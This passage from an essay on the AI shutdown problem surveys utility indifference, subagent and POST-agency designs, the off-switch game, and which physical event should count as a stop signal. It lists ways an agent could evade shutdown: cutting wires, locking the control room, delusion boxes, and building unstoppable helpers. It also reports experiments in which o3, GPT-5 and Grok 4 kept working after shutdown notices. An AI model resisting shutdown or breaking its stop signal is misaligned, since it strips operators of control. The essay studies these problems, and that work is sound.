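Both models still include the operator. The agent learns about the real world from what it observes, which includes her. In the planning world, she still reads the agent's reports, allots it computing time and decides which experiments matter, because the designers have changed only the effect of the button. The agent can therefore have a very good model of her and every ordinary reason to use it, but no reason to use it to avoid a press.

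An agent that plans for a world where the button doesn't work may also build things suited to that world, such as helpers that nobody can stop. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, raised this objection to the correction Holtman had proposed for his simulated car factory, in the discussion beneath *A Shutdown Problem Proposal*. He argued that before the button is pressed, the agent behaves as if it will pursue U_N forever, so it has no reason to make its successors obey the button. Another commenter replied that this is true of Holtman's first correction, which leaves the agent indifferent between stoppable and unstoppable helpers, but not of the second. In Holtman's simulation, the agent with the second correction could have built shutdown-resistant successors but did not. Wentworth suspected a mistake in the proof but had not found one. The simulation is good evidence about a small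 factory, but it can't settle what would happen in a world with many more ways to build a helper.

### Two subagents that are certain of opposite things

Wentworth and Lorell, who wrote that proposal, start from the helper problem. Their AI contains two subagents, one with the normal goal U_N and one with the shutdown goal U_S. Both must agree to each action, and if either refuses, the AI takes a default action. The first subagent plans as though the button will certainly stay unpressed, and the second as though it will certainly come out pressed. The first maximises

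E[U_N | do(button unpressed), observations]

The term "do" comes from the theory of causation and means setting a variable directly, cutting it off from whatever normally causes it. Learning that the button is unpressed can be evidence about other things. In the example of the coin and the arm, an unpressed button shows that the coin landed heads. If the button is instead set to unpressed, the coin is still as likely to land tails as heads. The gamble is then worth 5 with or without the arm, so the first subagent has no reason to build it.

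The subagents are certain of opposite things, so each can agree to give up control in the case it thinks will never happen. The first gives up control if the button is pressed, and the second if it isn't. Once the button's state is known, the subagent that was right controls the AI. Until then, each blocks any action that would leave it worse off than the default. The second would therefore veto creating a helper that pursued U_N and ignored the button.

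Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, formalise a simpler relative of this design, which they credit to Jessica Taylor and call causal indifference. A single agent chooses the plan with the highest value of

E[U_N | do(no press)] + E[U_S | do(press)]

Suppose an unstoppable helper would raise the value of the research agent's normal work from 10 to 12, and U_S subtracts 20 if any part of the system keeps running after a press. The plan with the unstoppable helper scores 12 − 20 = −8, and a plan with a stoppable helper scores 10 + 0 = 10. The agent therefore builds the stoppable helper, even though the calculation doesn't use the real chance of a press. An agent with the 2015 correction would have built the unstoppable one for the value of 12.

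In both designs, the agent needs to predict what would happen if the button were pressed and if it were not, but it does not need to know what leads people to press it. The drawback is that the agent's beliefs about the button are deliberately wrong. One commenter on *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* pointed out that the AI would bet heavily that the button's state has nothing to do with anyone pressing it, and would lose money to any agent that knew better. Wentworth first suggested adding a third subagent with accurate forecasts, which would trade against the other two until the AI's overall probabilities became sensible. He did not know whether this subagent would bring back the incentive to influence the button. If it did, the designers would have to choose between accurate forecasts and an agent with no incentive to influence the button.

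Another commenter noticed that neither subagent has any reason to let people near the button. Each has bet everything on the button's true state and wants an accurate reading of it, which people could prevent by cutting wires or blocking cameras. Both subagents would be content with the button in a guarded vault with nobody inside. An agent that sees no link between the operator and the button cannot value her ability to press it. Wentworth and Lorell say that the design does not make the AI maintain the button or look after its operators.

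The vetoes may also make the AI too cautious. A commenter gave the example of an investment that loses 1 in the first step and earns 10 in every later step. The subagent that is certain of an early shutdown counts only the loss and may veto the investment, though Wentworth replied that this depends on how U_S counts such losses. The choice of default action can also cause problems. If the default is to do nothing, which seems safest, and no other action scores higher under U_S, the second subagent can veto everything.

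### Agents that ignore how long they will run

Elliott Thornley's proposal starts instead from a theorem about when agents will interfere with their shutdown button. In Thorstad's presentation, the agent has three choices. It can leave the button alone, and someone presses it with probability g. It can try to prevent a press, which lowers the probability to f, or press the button itself, which raises it to h. Thornley assumes that the agent's preferences meet several conditions of rationality, such as preferring a higher chance of something it likes better, and that it does not care about tampering with the button for its own sake. Under these assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen without a press to what it expects after one reliably chooses prevention, and an agent with the opposite preference reliably presses the button.

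The theorem has no grip on an agent that lacks a preference between the two. That is why Thornley wants agents that prefer one history to another only when both are the same length. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proves that, together with some other conditions, this makes an agent maximise expected utility while ignoring the probability distribution over the lengths. Suppose that the research agent will run until either Tuesday or Friday:

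| Plan | Experiments finished if it stops on Tuesday | Experiments finished if it stops on Friday | Chance of running until Friday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work normally | 3 | 9 | 0.5 |
| Write reassuring reports | 2 | 8 | 0.9 |

An ordinary agent expects 6 experiments from normal work and 7.4 from writing the reports, so it writes them. Thornley's agent finds that normal work yields one more experiment whether it stops on Tuesday or Friday, so it works normally. The last column has no effect on its choice, and it would choose the same way however well it knew the operator's habits. Its designers only have to make sure that it can estimate the two middle columns.

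The estimates in those columns may also depend on people, for example on whether a colleague delivers her data by Friday. The agent then has reason to predict what the colleague will do, and even to press her for the data, because getting it on time raises its score for a run of a given length. Thornley's method removes only the value of changing the run's length.

The method that he and others devised for training such agents uses a reward called DReST, short for Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories. An agent plays the same small task several times, and the reward for a run shrinks each time the agent repeats a length it has already chosen. It does best by varying the lengths and working well within each. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, first tried this with simple agents in gridworlds. They score an agent on usefulness,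 which is how close it comes to the best possible result for whichever length it picks, and on neutrality, which measures how evenly it spreads its choices:

Neutrality = −Σ Pr(length) × log₂ Pr(length)

When there are two possible lengths, an agent that picks each half the time scores 1. One that picks the longer run nine times in ten scores about 0.47, and one that always picks the longer run scores 0. The simple agents learned to score well on both measures.

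In *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (2026), Cullen, Garland and colleagues extended the method to larger neural networks and to two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. On tasks held back from training, the gridworld agents scored 0.74 on usefulness under both learning algorithms, and 0.75 and 0.77 on neutrality. Both language models scored 1.00 on each measure. The gridworld agents were also 11% and 18% more useful than agents trained with a conventional reward.

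That last result doesn't rebut Thorstad's complaint that neutral agents waste opportunities, because the usefulness score doesn't count the loss he has in mind. It compares each run only with the best run of the same length, so it doesn't penalize an agent for picking a short one. Thorstad likens the agent to a man who reasons that he will either go to jail for tax evasion or not, that in both cases he would rather have kept his money, and that he should therefore not pay. The man forgets that not paying makes jail more likely. Ignoring how one's actions affect a probability is foolish in his case and in much ordinary work, but it is what the designers want with the stop button. Thornley's agent ignores its own influence on the length of a run, whether an operator's decision or something else ends it.

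In a harder test, the language models could give something up to influence when shutdown would occur, a choice they had not faced in training. Cullen and colleagues found that training cut the mean probability of doing so roughly in half. Qwen's fell from 0.62 to 0.30, and Llama's from 0.42 to 0.23. The share of prompts on which this was the model's most likely choice fell from 0.59 to 0.01 for Qwen and from 0.53 to zero for Llama. An agent with exactly the preferences that Thornley describes would never make this choice, so the training worked only in part. If an agent faced ten such choices independently and had a 0.23 probability of making the sacrifice each time, it would try to influence its shutdown at least once with a probability of about 93%.

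### When a press tells the agent something

All of these designs stop the agent from acting on what it knows about the operator's decision. In *The Off-Switch Game*, by Stuart Russell and three co-authors, that decision is instead the agent's reason for leaving the button alone. The agent wants whatever the operator wants but does not know exactly what that is. It can act at once without consulting her, tell her what it intends and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, she can press the button or let it go ahead.

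The simplified version in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) assumes the action is either good or bad. Suppose the research agent wants to delete old data to make room for new experiments. It thinks there is a 0.6 probability that this would be worth +10 to the operator and a 0.4 probability that it would be worth −10. Being off is worth 0.

| Agent's choice | Result if the action is good (0.6) | Result if the action is bad (0.4) | Expected value |
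|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for an operator who knows which it is | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Wait for a button that goes off at random half the time | 5 on average | −5 on average | 1 |

Waiting for the well-informed operator is worth 6 because she blocks the action exactly when it would do harm. The agent leaves the button alone because it expects to learn something from her. The random button stops good and bad deletions equally often, so waiting for it is worth less than acting at once. *The Off-Switch Game* proves more generally that if an agent treats the person as a random event unrelated to the value of its action, waiting is never better than the better of its other two choices.

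In this framework, an agent that treats a button press as a natural event, like the weather, has no reason to leave the button working. To have a reason, it would need to represent how the operator's decision depends on what is good for her, which is a fairly demanding kind of human model. This is awkward for anyone who wants the agent to avoid modeling people.

Suppose the operator gives the wrong answer with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth 0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e, or 6 − 10e, which is better than acting at once if e is below 0.4, the agent's own chance of being wrong if it acts. If the agent becomes 95% sure that the deletion is good, acting at once is worth 9 and waiting is worth 9.5 − 10e, so waiting is better only if she errs less than one time in twenty. An agent that is completely certain defers only to a perfectly rational person.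 *The Off-Switch Game* gives the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car is sure of its task and the toddler is not a good judge of driving, so the car should not offer the child an off switch.

Asking the person may also lower the agent's utility. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), when the agent is certain and the person is rational, waiting for her is worth exactly as much as the agent's best choice alone, minus any utility lost by asking. Even a small loss then makes the agent act without her.

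The person may also know less than the agent, a possibility the original game excludes. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives each side information that the other lacks. In this game, letting the two communicate more never lowers their expected joint payoff, but a limited channel between them can make the agent defer less. This can happen when the person tells the agent what she knows. The agent then has less to learn from her decision, so she has less control over the outcome even though their joint result improves.

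### Agents that are wrong about the operator

An agent that defers because a press is evidence has to interpret that evidence correctly. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how one programming error can prevent this. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the off-switch game, a machine learns what a person values by watching what she does.

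In Carey's first game, a safe action gives a reward of 1, and a risky action gives 2 or −50 with equal probability, depending on a fact about the person's values that only she knows. In one game out of ten, the agent's formula for her values has a plus sign where a minus sign should be, so the agent calculates the risky reward as 2 or 54. Both are greater than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever she tells it. The error and the bad case coincide in 5% of games, which lowers the average reward by 2.5. Even if all the other games gave the maximum reward of 2, they would add only 1.9, so the average would be negative.

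Adding a shutdown command doesn't help, because a faulty agent carries on after receiving it, having calculated that this is worth at least 2. Carey then hard-codes the agent to shut down whenever it receives the command, regardless of its calculations. The person can now ask for the safe action and order a shutdown if the agent ignores her. She scores 1 when the agent works properly, which it does in nine out of ten games, and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.9.

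Carey probably makes the best available argument for tying shutdown to a signal. With a hard-coded response, the operator relies on one small module that engineers can check. An agent that reasons its way to deference needs correct beliefs about what she values, how often she errs and what her press means, and those beliefs come from the same code or training that may have caused the trouble. But the module acts only when a command reaches it. When Carey gave the faulty agent a way to avoid the situations in which the button works, the agent used it, and the average outcome turned negative again.

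Thorstad's argument that a sensible agent will heed a human warning fails if the agent is badly confused about what people want. A single sign error confuses Carey's faulty agent in this way. How often training produces this kind of confusion is an open question. A stop button exists for the times when it does, so its operators cannot assume the agent has good judgement.

### What the operator still has to do

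A hard-coded response settles what the agent does after a press. Whether people are safe also depends on the press coming when it should. Carey and Everitt make this precise in a definition they call shutdown instructability, which combines three conditions:

- Obedience: if the request to shut down comes, the system and all its helpers shut down with certainty. In symbols, P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1, where H = 0 is the request and S = 0 is the shutdown.
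- Vigilance: the human requests shutdown whenever, on the information she has, letting the system continue is worse in expectation than stopping it.
- Caution: people would be no worse off than some neutral level if the system were to shut down, so E[U] with S = 0 is at least zero.

The caution condition is necessary because an obedient agent can make itself indispensable. If a research agent takes over its building's cooling and fire alarms, a vigilant operator may correctly decide not to press the button.

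Carey and Everitt prove that when all three conditions hold, the agent has non-negative expected value for the person. If continuing would be worse than stopping, a vigilant person asks for a shutdown and an obedient agent complies. If she does not ask, continuing is at least as good as stopping. Caution ensures that stopping has non-negative expected value for her.

Obedience is defined only in terms of a request and a shutdown, and the "do" in its definition makes the cause of the request irrelevant. Engineers could replace H with a voltage and the condition would work as before. Vigilance, however, depends on the operator. Suppose the agent always stops on command and plans a deletion worth +10 with probability 0.3 and −10 otherwise. If the operator can tell good deletions from bad ones and stops the bad ones, the expected value is 3. If she never looks, it is −4, even though the agent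 is the same. If she looks but can't tell them apart, vigilance requires her to press every time, so the expected value is 0 and the agent never gets any work done.

Carey and Everitt therefore describe instructability as a property of an agent and a particular human together. They also prove that an obedient agent that ensures vigilance will not obstruct the human if her values change, provided she remains vigilant afterward. In that case, letting the agent run leaves her at least as well off as shutting it down.

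Designs that make the agent indifferent to the button meet these conditions only under a further assumption. Carey and Everitt show that utility indifference and causal indifference can both lead to instructability, but each proof assumes that an agent indifferent to the button will leave its operator vigilant. This is a large assumption, because although such an agent has no reason to lie to the operator to avoid a press, it also has no reason to tell her what she would need to know to decide whether to press.

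They offer an algorithm that avoids the assumption by imposing the three conditions directly as constraints on the agent. But the algorithm needs the human's true utility function to check vigilance and caution, and designers who knew that function could simply build an agent to maximise it. For practical use they suggest partial substitutes, such as having AI advisers debate a plan in front of the operator, or inspecting a system's internal workings for signs of deception. None of these guarantees vigilance, as their theorems require.

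Designers can therefore remove the operator from some parts of the system but not others. They can keep her out of the agent's goal, and Carey's small verified module is a strong reason to do so. They cannot really keep her out of a capable agent's forecasts, because she affects much more than the button. They can prevent the forecast of a press from influencing the agent's choices, but the agent then wastes long runs, loses bets or fails to prepare for being stopped. Whatever the signal, safety still depends on her, because the agent stops in time only if she notices that it should.

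## Which physical event counts as the signal?

When the operator does notice that the research agent should stop, whether her action has any effect depends on which event the designers chose as the signal. They could define the agent's goal by any of the five links between her decision and the agent's response. Each choice leaves some way for the agent to satisfy the wording of its goal without stopping when she tries to shut it down.

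| Event that the goal names | What the agent has to identify | How the agent can satisfy the goal while she fails to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| The operator decides to stop the agent | Her state of mind | It talks her out of the decision, or wrongly concludes that she hasn't made it |
| Somebody presses the button | The movement of one object in a room | It locks the control room, or swaps the labels so that she presses a dummy |
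| The voltage on the wire rises above 3 volts | The electrical state of one wire | It disconnects the button from the wire |
| The controller sends the stop message | What another computer does | It changes the controller's program so that no message goes out |
| The agent receives the message | One of its own inputs | It cuts the wire, unplugs its network cable or filters the message out |

Defining the signal as an early event in the signal path leaves fewer places where a break lets the agent keep running. Suppose somebody cuts the wire behind the shutdown button. If the signal is the button press, the press still counts, so an agent that learns of it in some other way, perhaps from a camera in the control room, has to stop. If the signal is the received message, no message arrives and the agent may carry on, even if it cut the wire itself and watched the operator press the button.

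The later links in the chain from human decision to shutdown signal are easier to define. A few lines of code can check whether a message has arrived. Recognising a button press requires a description of the button that covers every way of pressing it. Nobody can write a comparable test for a change of mind.

Holtman suggests that an operations centre regularly send the agent signed permission to continue, and that the agent treat a missing permission as a press of the stop button. This closes one of the gaps, because cutting the wire then stops the agent instead of blocking the stop signal.

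An agent can also break the signal's path without trying to avoid shutdown. The research agent might filter out unexpected network messages to save computing time and discard the stop message with them. If its goal defines the shutdown command as a received message, the agent has not disobeyed, because it did not receive the stop message.

Even in much simpler systems, a measured signal can have a different cause from the intended one. Soares and colleagues recall a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell used a genetic algorithm, a program that improves designs by trial and selection, to evolve an oscillator. One resulting circuit used the tracks on the computer's motherboard as a radio and picked up oscillating signals from nearby machines. A meter on its output would have shown the intended oscillation even though the circuit was not generating it.

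### Readings and states of the world

A received message is an observation, something that reaches the agent through its inputs. A button press, a voltage and a sent message are states of the world, which hold whether or not the agent detects them. If the wire carries 5 volts but the agent's faulty meter shows 0, the state is 5 volts and the observation is 0.

In the 2015 shutdown model, Press is a set of observations, and in the simplest version the agent can observe only "pressed" or "not pressed". The formula therefore treats a press that the agent failed to detect the same as no press.

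Holtman's definition refers to the state of the button itself. His reward function depends on whether the button is currently unpressed, newly pressed or pressed at some earlier step. The agent learns which of these holds through what Holtman calls sensor functions, each of which returns one definite answer rather than a probability. His proofs assume that these functions are accurate, so they apply only where the reading matches the button's state. He acknowledges that a real sensing system can fail, for example when somebody builds an object that closely resembles a car and the system counts it as one, but he leaves that problem aside.

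Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, asked what agents do when they can make the two disagree. Their delusion box is any mechanism that lets an agent rewrite its inputs before they reach it. The world produces an observation, oᵉ, the agent supplies a program, d, and what the agent then receives is

o = d(oᵉ)

In "Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents", Ring and Orseau give an agent a "delusion box", which lets it choose a function, d, that alters its observations before it receives them. At the start, d leaves the observations unchanged. They compare four idealised learning agents that respectively value reward, reaching a goal, predicting their next input and gaining knowledge. They argue, without claiming complete proofs, that all but the knowledge-seeking agent will use the box.

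The agent that values reward can set the box to show the maximum reward, 1, at every step. Let P be the probability it assigns to having such a box, and r the average reward it expects from honest work. Using the box gives an expected average reward of at least P, and not using it gives at most P × r + (1 − P). Using the box is therefore better once P exceeds 1/(2 − r), which is two thirds if r is 0.5. The agent can explore until it is that confident.

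The agent with a goal needs much less confidence to choose the box. Its goal depends only on its observations, and each step of delay halves the value of success. If three faked observations would satisfy the goal and honest work would take ten steps, the box is better once P exceeds 2³/2¹⁰, or 1 in 128. The knowledge-seeking agent has no lasting use for the box because it learns nothing from inputs it wrote itself.

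An agent can manipulate a shutdown goal that depends on observations in the same way. If it prefers to keep operating, it can set the box to show 0 volts, so that all its later observations fall outside Press and U_N applies permanently. If it prefers the shutdown case, it can set the box to show 5 volts without anyone touching the button.

### Making the goal depend on the button itself

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, responded to the delusion box with a goal that the agent evaluates in two steps. The agent first infers a model of the world from its actions and observations, then calculates utility from the state of that model. Hibbard compares this with his concern for his dogs, who are out of sight in the kitchen. Watching a film changes what he sees, but not his beliefs about the dogs or his wish for them to be well.

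In Hibbard's first example, three yes-or-no variables follow a fixed cycle, except that at each step one of them has a 1% chance of taking the wrong value. The agent sees two of the variables and scores a point whenever it correctly guesses the third. It can also overwrite what it sees, but this doesn't change the hidden variable, and it deprives the agent of the information it needs to guess. After 70 steps without looking, the chance that nothing has disturbed the cycle is only about half. In the second example, the agent can see the variable it has to predict, as it would see a voltage, and the variable takes a new random value every fourth step. Hibbard argues that the agent leaves its inputs alone in both cases.

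This protection depends on the world being unpredictable. Hibbard notes that in a world without chance, an agent with an accurate model gains nothing from further observation. An operator's decision to press a button is hard to predict, so an agent whose goal depends on it would ordinarily want to keep observing.

The research agent shows how much this can matter. Suppose the chance of a press is 0.25. Carrying on is worth 10 if nobody presses the button, shutting down is worth 10 if somebody does, and the wrong choice in either case is worth 0. With a working meter, the agent always chooses correctly and gets 10. Now suppose it fixes the meter at 0 volts:

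- If its goal depends on the reading, it still gets 10, because it never observes a press.
- If its goal depends on the button, it has to guess. Its best guess is to carry on, which is worth 0.75 × 10 = 7.5, so it prefers a working meter.

The 2015 utility indifference correction cancels this advantage. An agent with a fixed meter expects a utility of 10 if the button is not pressed and 0 if it is, because it would miss the command, so the correction adds 10 whenever the button is pressed. The agent's total is again 10, and it becomes indifferent to whether it can detect a press. Designers who define shutdown by the button instead of the reading therefore also have to check that the rest of the goal gives the agent a reason to find out whether the button has been pressed.

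### Finding the button in a learned model

A goal about the button requires something in the agent's model that represents the button. Hibbard distinguishes three situations. In chess, the designers know the whole environment and can program both the model and the goal. If they know nothing about the environment, they can't write such a goal. In the physical world, they know only part of the environment, so they have to describe what they care about using text, images, measurements or other means. The agent then has to match that description to some part of the model it learns. Hibbard assumes that suitable matching algorithms exist and doesn't discuss how they work.

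He lists several ways in which the match can fail, and each has a counterpart in the control room:

- The model may contain nothing that fits. An agent that learned only from network logs may represent stop messages but no button.
- Several things may fit. The description "red button by the door" may match the fire alarm too, or the agent may represent a press during a drill and a press in an emergency as unrelated events.
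- The match may change as the agent learns. An agent that comes to understand the wiring may replace its single idea of "the button" with separate representations of a spring, two contacts and a relay, none of which is obviously the button.

Chance can also distort the agent's model. Hibbard points out that even with three variables, a run of coincidences could teach the agent that the world depends on one of its own actions when it doesn't. If operators happened to press the button mostly after failed experiments, the research agent might learn to treat a failed experiment as part of what a press is. Hibbard considers such errors very unlikely in his example after enough training, and he expects designers of complex agents to write descriptions flexible enough to find their targets. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* warns that an agent with an inaccurate model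 faces simpler dangers than self-delusion, just as a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself.

A critic raised this objection in an online discussion of Holtman's corrigibility paper, arguing that its result covers only a known environment and an agent with a known ontology (the set of things its world model contains). In that setting, designers can point to the event "button pressed". The critic said that nobody knows how to do this robustly for agents in general and that the paper should have stated the assumption.

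Holtman called the claim that nobody knows how to pick out a shutdown signal in an agent's model "deeply misleading". He said engineers routinely do this for simple two-valued signals such as stop buttons, in both hand-written and learned models. If they can't read a learned model, they can test it and then keep the agent in conditions like those of the tests. He advised against building an agent that might redesign its whole way of reasoning.

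The critic then asked how an agent with a single input of 0 or 1 could tell worlds in which people press the button from worlds in which a rock falls on it. Holtman replied that his agent isn't meant to tell them apart. Any press stops it, whatever the cause, because he doesn't trust a learned classifier to distinguish people from rocks in every future emergency. When the critic doubted that anyone could keep an advanced agent's environment from changing, Holtman gave the example of an agent that makes paperclips. Its owners would use physical barriers, human oversight and other measures to keep it inside the factory and to keep intruders and radically new technology out. Each measure would lower the risk, though he accepted that it would never reach zero.

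If the agent ignores the cause of a press, it doesn't have to recognise people, but its goal could still concern either the input or the button. If the goal concerns the input, identifying the signal is trivial, but the agent can satisfy the goal by rewriting the input. Rewriting the input doesn't help with a goal about the button, but the designers then have to find the button in the agent's model. Holtman's formulas refer to the button, while the routine engineering he cites mostly deals with inputs. Keeping the agent in tested conditions is reasonable advice for a factory, but it is much harder to follow with a research agent whose job is to discover new things.

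Watching an agent stop is weak evidence of which event it has learned to respond to. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) cites proofs from 2025 that gaps between an agent's model and its actual environment strictly limit what observers can infer about its goals from its behaviour. Changes in conditions after training limit these inferences further. The 2026 evaluation therefore judges an agent's actions against its internal beliefs as well as the true situation. An agent that carries on after someone presses a stop button may not believe the button was pressed, or may believe it and not care. Engineers would repair a sensor in the first case and the goal in the second.

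Experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal, but only under strong assumptions. The agent must see everything relevant, maximise its utility perfectly and keep the same goal in new situations, and the experimenters must be free to design those situations. In the control room, they could press the button with the wire cut, or raise the voltage with nobody in the room. Each of the five links can occur or not, which gives 32 combinations. An agent that stopped correctly in all 32 might still have learned only to stop during tests. We do not yet know whether today's language models represent a press separately from a message that reports one.

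Arbital treats the stop button as a simple case of the wider problem of making a goal depend on an observation or other fact without giving the AI a reason to manipulate that fact. Human values would be a far more complicated case. If designers can't reliably identify what represents a button inside a learned model, they are unlikely to do better with something like human welfare.

### Asking the agent to stop

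Thorstad replaces the button with a shutdown request, which avoids fixing the event in advance because pressing a button is only one way to make a request. The agent has to obey requests, and not prevent them, only in certain circumstances, C. He concentrates on those in which the agent's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction.

An operator can request a shutdown through more than one channel, so if the button jams, she can type a message or shout. She can also explain why she wants the agent to stop and how urgent it is, which a voltage can't convey. Thorstad's argument that a sensible agent will heed a warning depends on this extra information.

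A language model may also recognise a request more easily than a voltage. A theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar assumes that an agent is equally likely to learn any goal that fits its training, however that goal treats unfamiliar situations. On that assumption, agents will probably avoid shutdown in some new situations. Thorstad objects that current models learn general concepts such as theft, so a model that refuses to steal a garden snake will probably also refuse to steal an albino snake. A model that has read millions of examples of people asking others to stop has probably learned a general concept of such requests. Its training gives it much less help in deciding whether 2.9 volts on a worn cable counts as a press.

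Counting a verbal request as the shutdown signal makes the definition considerably less precise. In Thorstad's formal model, a request is one of the moves open to the human, as definite as a button press. In a control room, the agent has to decide whether "we should probably wrap this up" is a request, whether the word "stop" in a document it is reading is addressed to it, and whether a joke counts. An engineer can check in advance whether a program responds to 3 volts, but can't list every sentence that asks for a shutdown. An agent with an incentive to keep running can therefore interpret a sentence in its own favour instead of having to cut a wire.

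If designers wrote Thorstad's circumstances C into the agent's rule, the agent would also have to judge whether those circumstances held. It would have to obey only when its actions would lead to catastrophe, so an agent that wrongly believed its plan was harmless would conclude that the rule did not apply. A rule that covers every request avoids this problem but gives up the flexibility that Thorstad wanted from C.

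Thorstad describes an experiment in which unclear requests seem to have caused much of the resistance to shutdown. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 leading models a series of maths problems, which the models fetched one at a time with a command. Partway through, they told the models that the next use of the command would run a shutdown script. They counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted 88% to 95% of the time.

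An explicit instruction to comply with shutdown reduced resistance to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that the instruction "should take priority over literally any other instruction" reduced its resistance to 2%. Google DeepMind's interpretability team then told three leading models exactly how to shut themselves down, by continuing to use the command, and the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when the team told the models that the shutdown was meant to wipe them and replace them with a more capable system.

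Thorstad cautions against inferring much about catastrophic cases from these results, since the models faced a harmless task and most of the 13 showed little resistance. The results also suggest that a shutdown request works most reliably when it is nearly as specific as a button. The models that stopped every time had been told which event would trigger the shutdown and what action to take. A person raising the alarm about an agent's unexpected behaviour may not have time to write such exact instructions.

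## What would such a system protect?

A rule that names an event determines what the agent does once the event occurs. It doesn't by itself give the agent a reason to keep the event possible. If the wire behind the stop button corrodes, an agent that has to stop at 3 volts can leave the wire as it is without ever breaking its rule. For the operator to be able to stop the agent next year as she can today, four things have to survive:

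| What has to survive | An example of losing it | Does a goal that names the voltage protect it? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's response to the signal | The agent starts a helper program that ignores the signal | In part |
| The signal path | Damp corrodes the wire and nobody repairs it | No, because the voltage never rises and the normal goal keeps applying |
| The operator's access to the button | The agent locks the control room to protect its equipment | No, because nobody can raise the voltage |
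| The operator's freedom to decide | She dares not press because the laboratory can't run without the agent | No, because the goal contains nothing about her |

A goal defined by the button press covers slightly more than one defined by the signal, because a press still counts when the wire is dead. But it doesn't cover the case where the operator can't get into the room to press the button.

Soares and colleagues wrote that a corrigible agent should tend to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least notify the programmers. Their five formal requirements do not include this. The closest one requires the agent to build only helpers that obey shutdown commands, which utility indifference does not meet at all.

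### Why an indifferent agent leaves out the brakes

Soares and colleagues illustrate the failure with a construction project. The agent writes the software that will run all the heavy machinery. It can include code that safely stops the machines when somebody presses the shutdown button, but writing this code takes time.

Suppose the building is worth 1,000 units under U_N, and the delay lowers that to 999. If somebody presses the button and the machines halt, U_S gives 0. If the machines carry on with nobody in control, U_S gives −1,000,000, because a crane may be swinging a load over people's heads. The correction f is the value of U_N without a press minus the value of U_S with one:

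| | Without halting code | With halting code |
|---|---|---|
| U_N if nobody presses | 1,000 | 999 |
| U_S if somebody presses | −1,000,000 | 0 |
| Correction, f | 1,001,000 | 999 |
| Total after a press, U_S + f | 1,000 | 999 |

The agent leaves out the halting code because doing so makes it one unit better off whether or not the button is pressed. The correction cancels the entire loss from the disaster. A harsher U_S doesn't help, because the correction would grow to match even if the runaway machines counted for minus a billion.

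The general statement is Theorem 6 of the 2015 paper. Let v_N(a) be the value of action a under U_N if nobody presses the button, and v_S(a) its value under U_S if somebody does. Take two actions, a and b, with

v_N(a) − v_N(b) = ε > 0 and v_S(b) − v_S(a) = δ > 0

The agent prefers a, however small ε is and however large δ is. In the example, ε is 1 and δ is a million.

The correction makes the agent plan as though nobody will press the button, which is what made it attractive, but such an agent has no use for halting code. Soares and colleagues therefore see a conflict between building only stoppable helpers and otherwise maximising U_N. They leave open how much time and effort an agent should spend on staying stoppable. They reject "at all costs" because the agent might then use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down. They add that Armstrong's version of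 the correction avoids this failure, though it still makes the agent act on false beliefs and take bad gambles.

Theorem 6 concerns only what the agent will give up to write the halting code. If the code takes no effort, the agent is indifferent to it, and if the code helps with the building, the agent writes it. Holtman expects the code to help often, because an agent that is unsure what it will need later gains from helpers that it can halt and redirect, such as a crane that can stop in a high wind. This is plausible, but it gives the agent a reason to build helpers that obey the agent itself. The agent can pass on an operator's command that reaches it, but if the agent has crashed, nobody stops the crane.

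### What the agent keeps without being told

Holtman also traces part of the 2015 result to its mathematical model, in which the agent's goal is outside the world, so nothing can alter it. A real agent stores its goal in a computer, and Holtman proves that an agent with his correction has a reason to protect the stored shutdown goal whenever there is some chance that the button will be pressed.

Holtman's car factory example shows why the agent would leave its shutdown goal alone. Over the steps remaining after the button is pressed, petrol cars would have earned 380 points and electric cars earn 190, so the correction adds the difference of 190. If the agent had earlier altered its stored shutdown goal, and its electric cars therefore earned only 100 points by the original goal, the correction would still be 190, because Holtman calculates it for an agent whose shutdown goal is intact. The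 agent's total would then be 290 instead of 380.

If the electric assembly line breaks down before the press, an agent with an intact shutdown goal would also earn 0, so the payment rises to 380 and the total is 380 again. The agent loses nothing by letting the line fail, so it protects the goal it will pursue after a press but not the equipment it needs for that goal.

Holtman confirmed this in a simulation in which a physical process would disable electric car production at step 10 unless the agent built one car fewer at step 3. An uncorrected agent built one fewer to keep production running, but the corrected agent didn't. After the button press, the corrected agent built electric cars for three steps and then built nothing.

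### A penalty for losing the means to shut down

He therefore added a penalty, g, to the agent's normal goal:

g = −10,000 if V_S < 5, and 0 otherwise

V_S is the value an agent with only the shutdown goal could still achieve from the current state of the world. With the penalty, the simulated agent gave up one car and kept the electric line working. The size of g doesn't depend on when the press comes, so the agent has no reason to lobby. Holtman adds a sixth requirement to the 2015 list, that the agent should maintain the sensors and actuators it needs for a minimally successful shutdown.

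The penalty can also lead an agent to build helpers that can be stopped. In another simulation, the agent could build a second petrol line run by a helper that obeyed a stop command, or use the same resources to build one run by a helper that ignored it. The corrected agent was indifferent between them, while the agent with the penalty built the stoppable one. Holtman also tried multiplying the correction by 0.9, so that the agent cared slightly about what happened after the press. That agent also chose the stoppable helper, but it lobbied for a later press in two steps.

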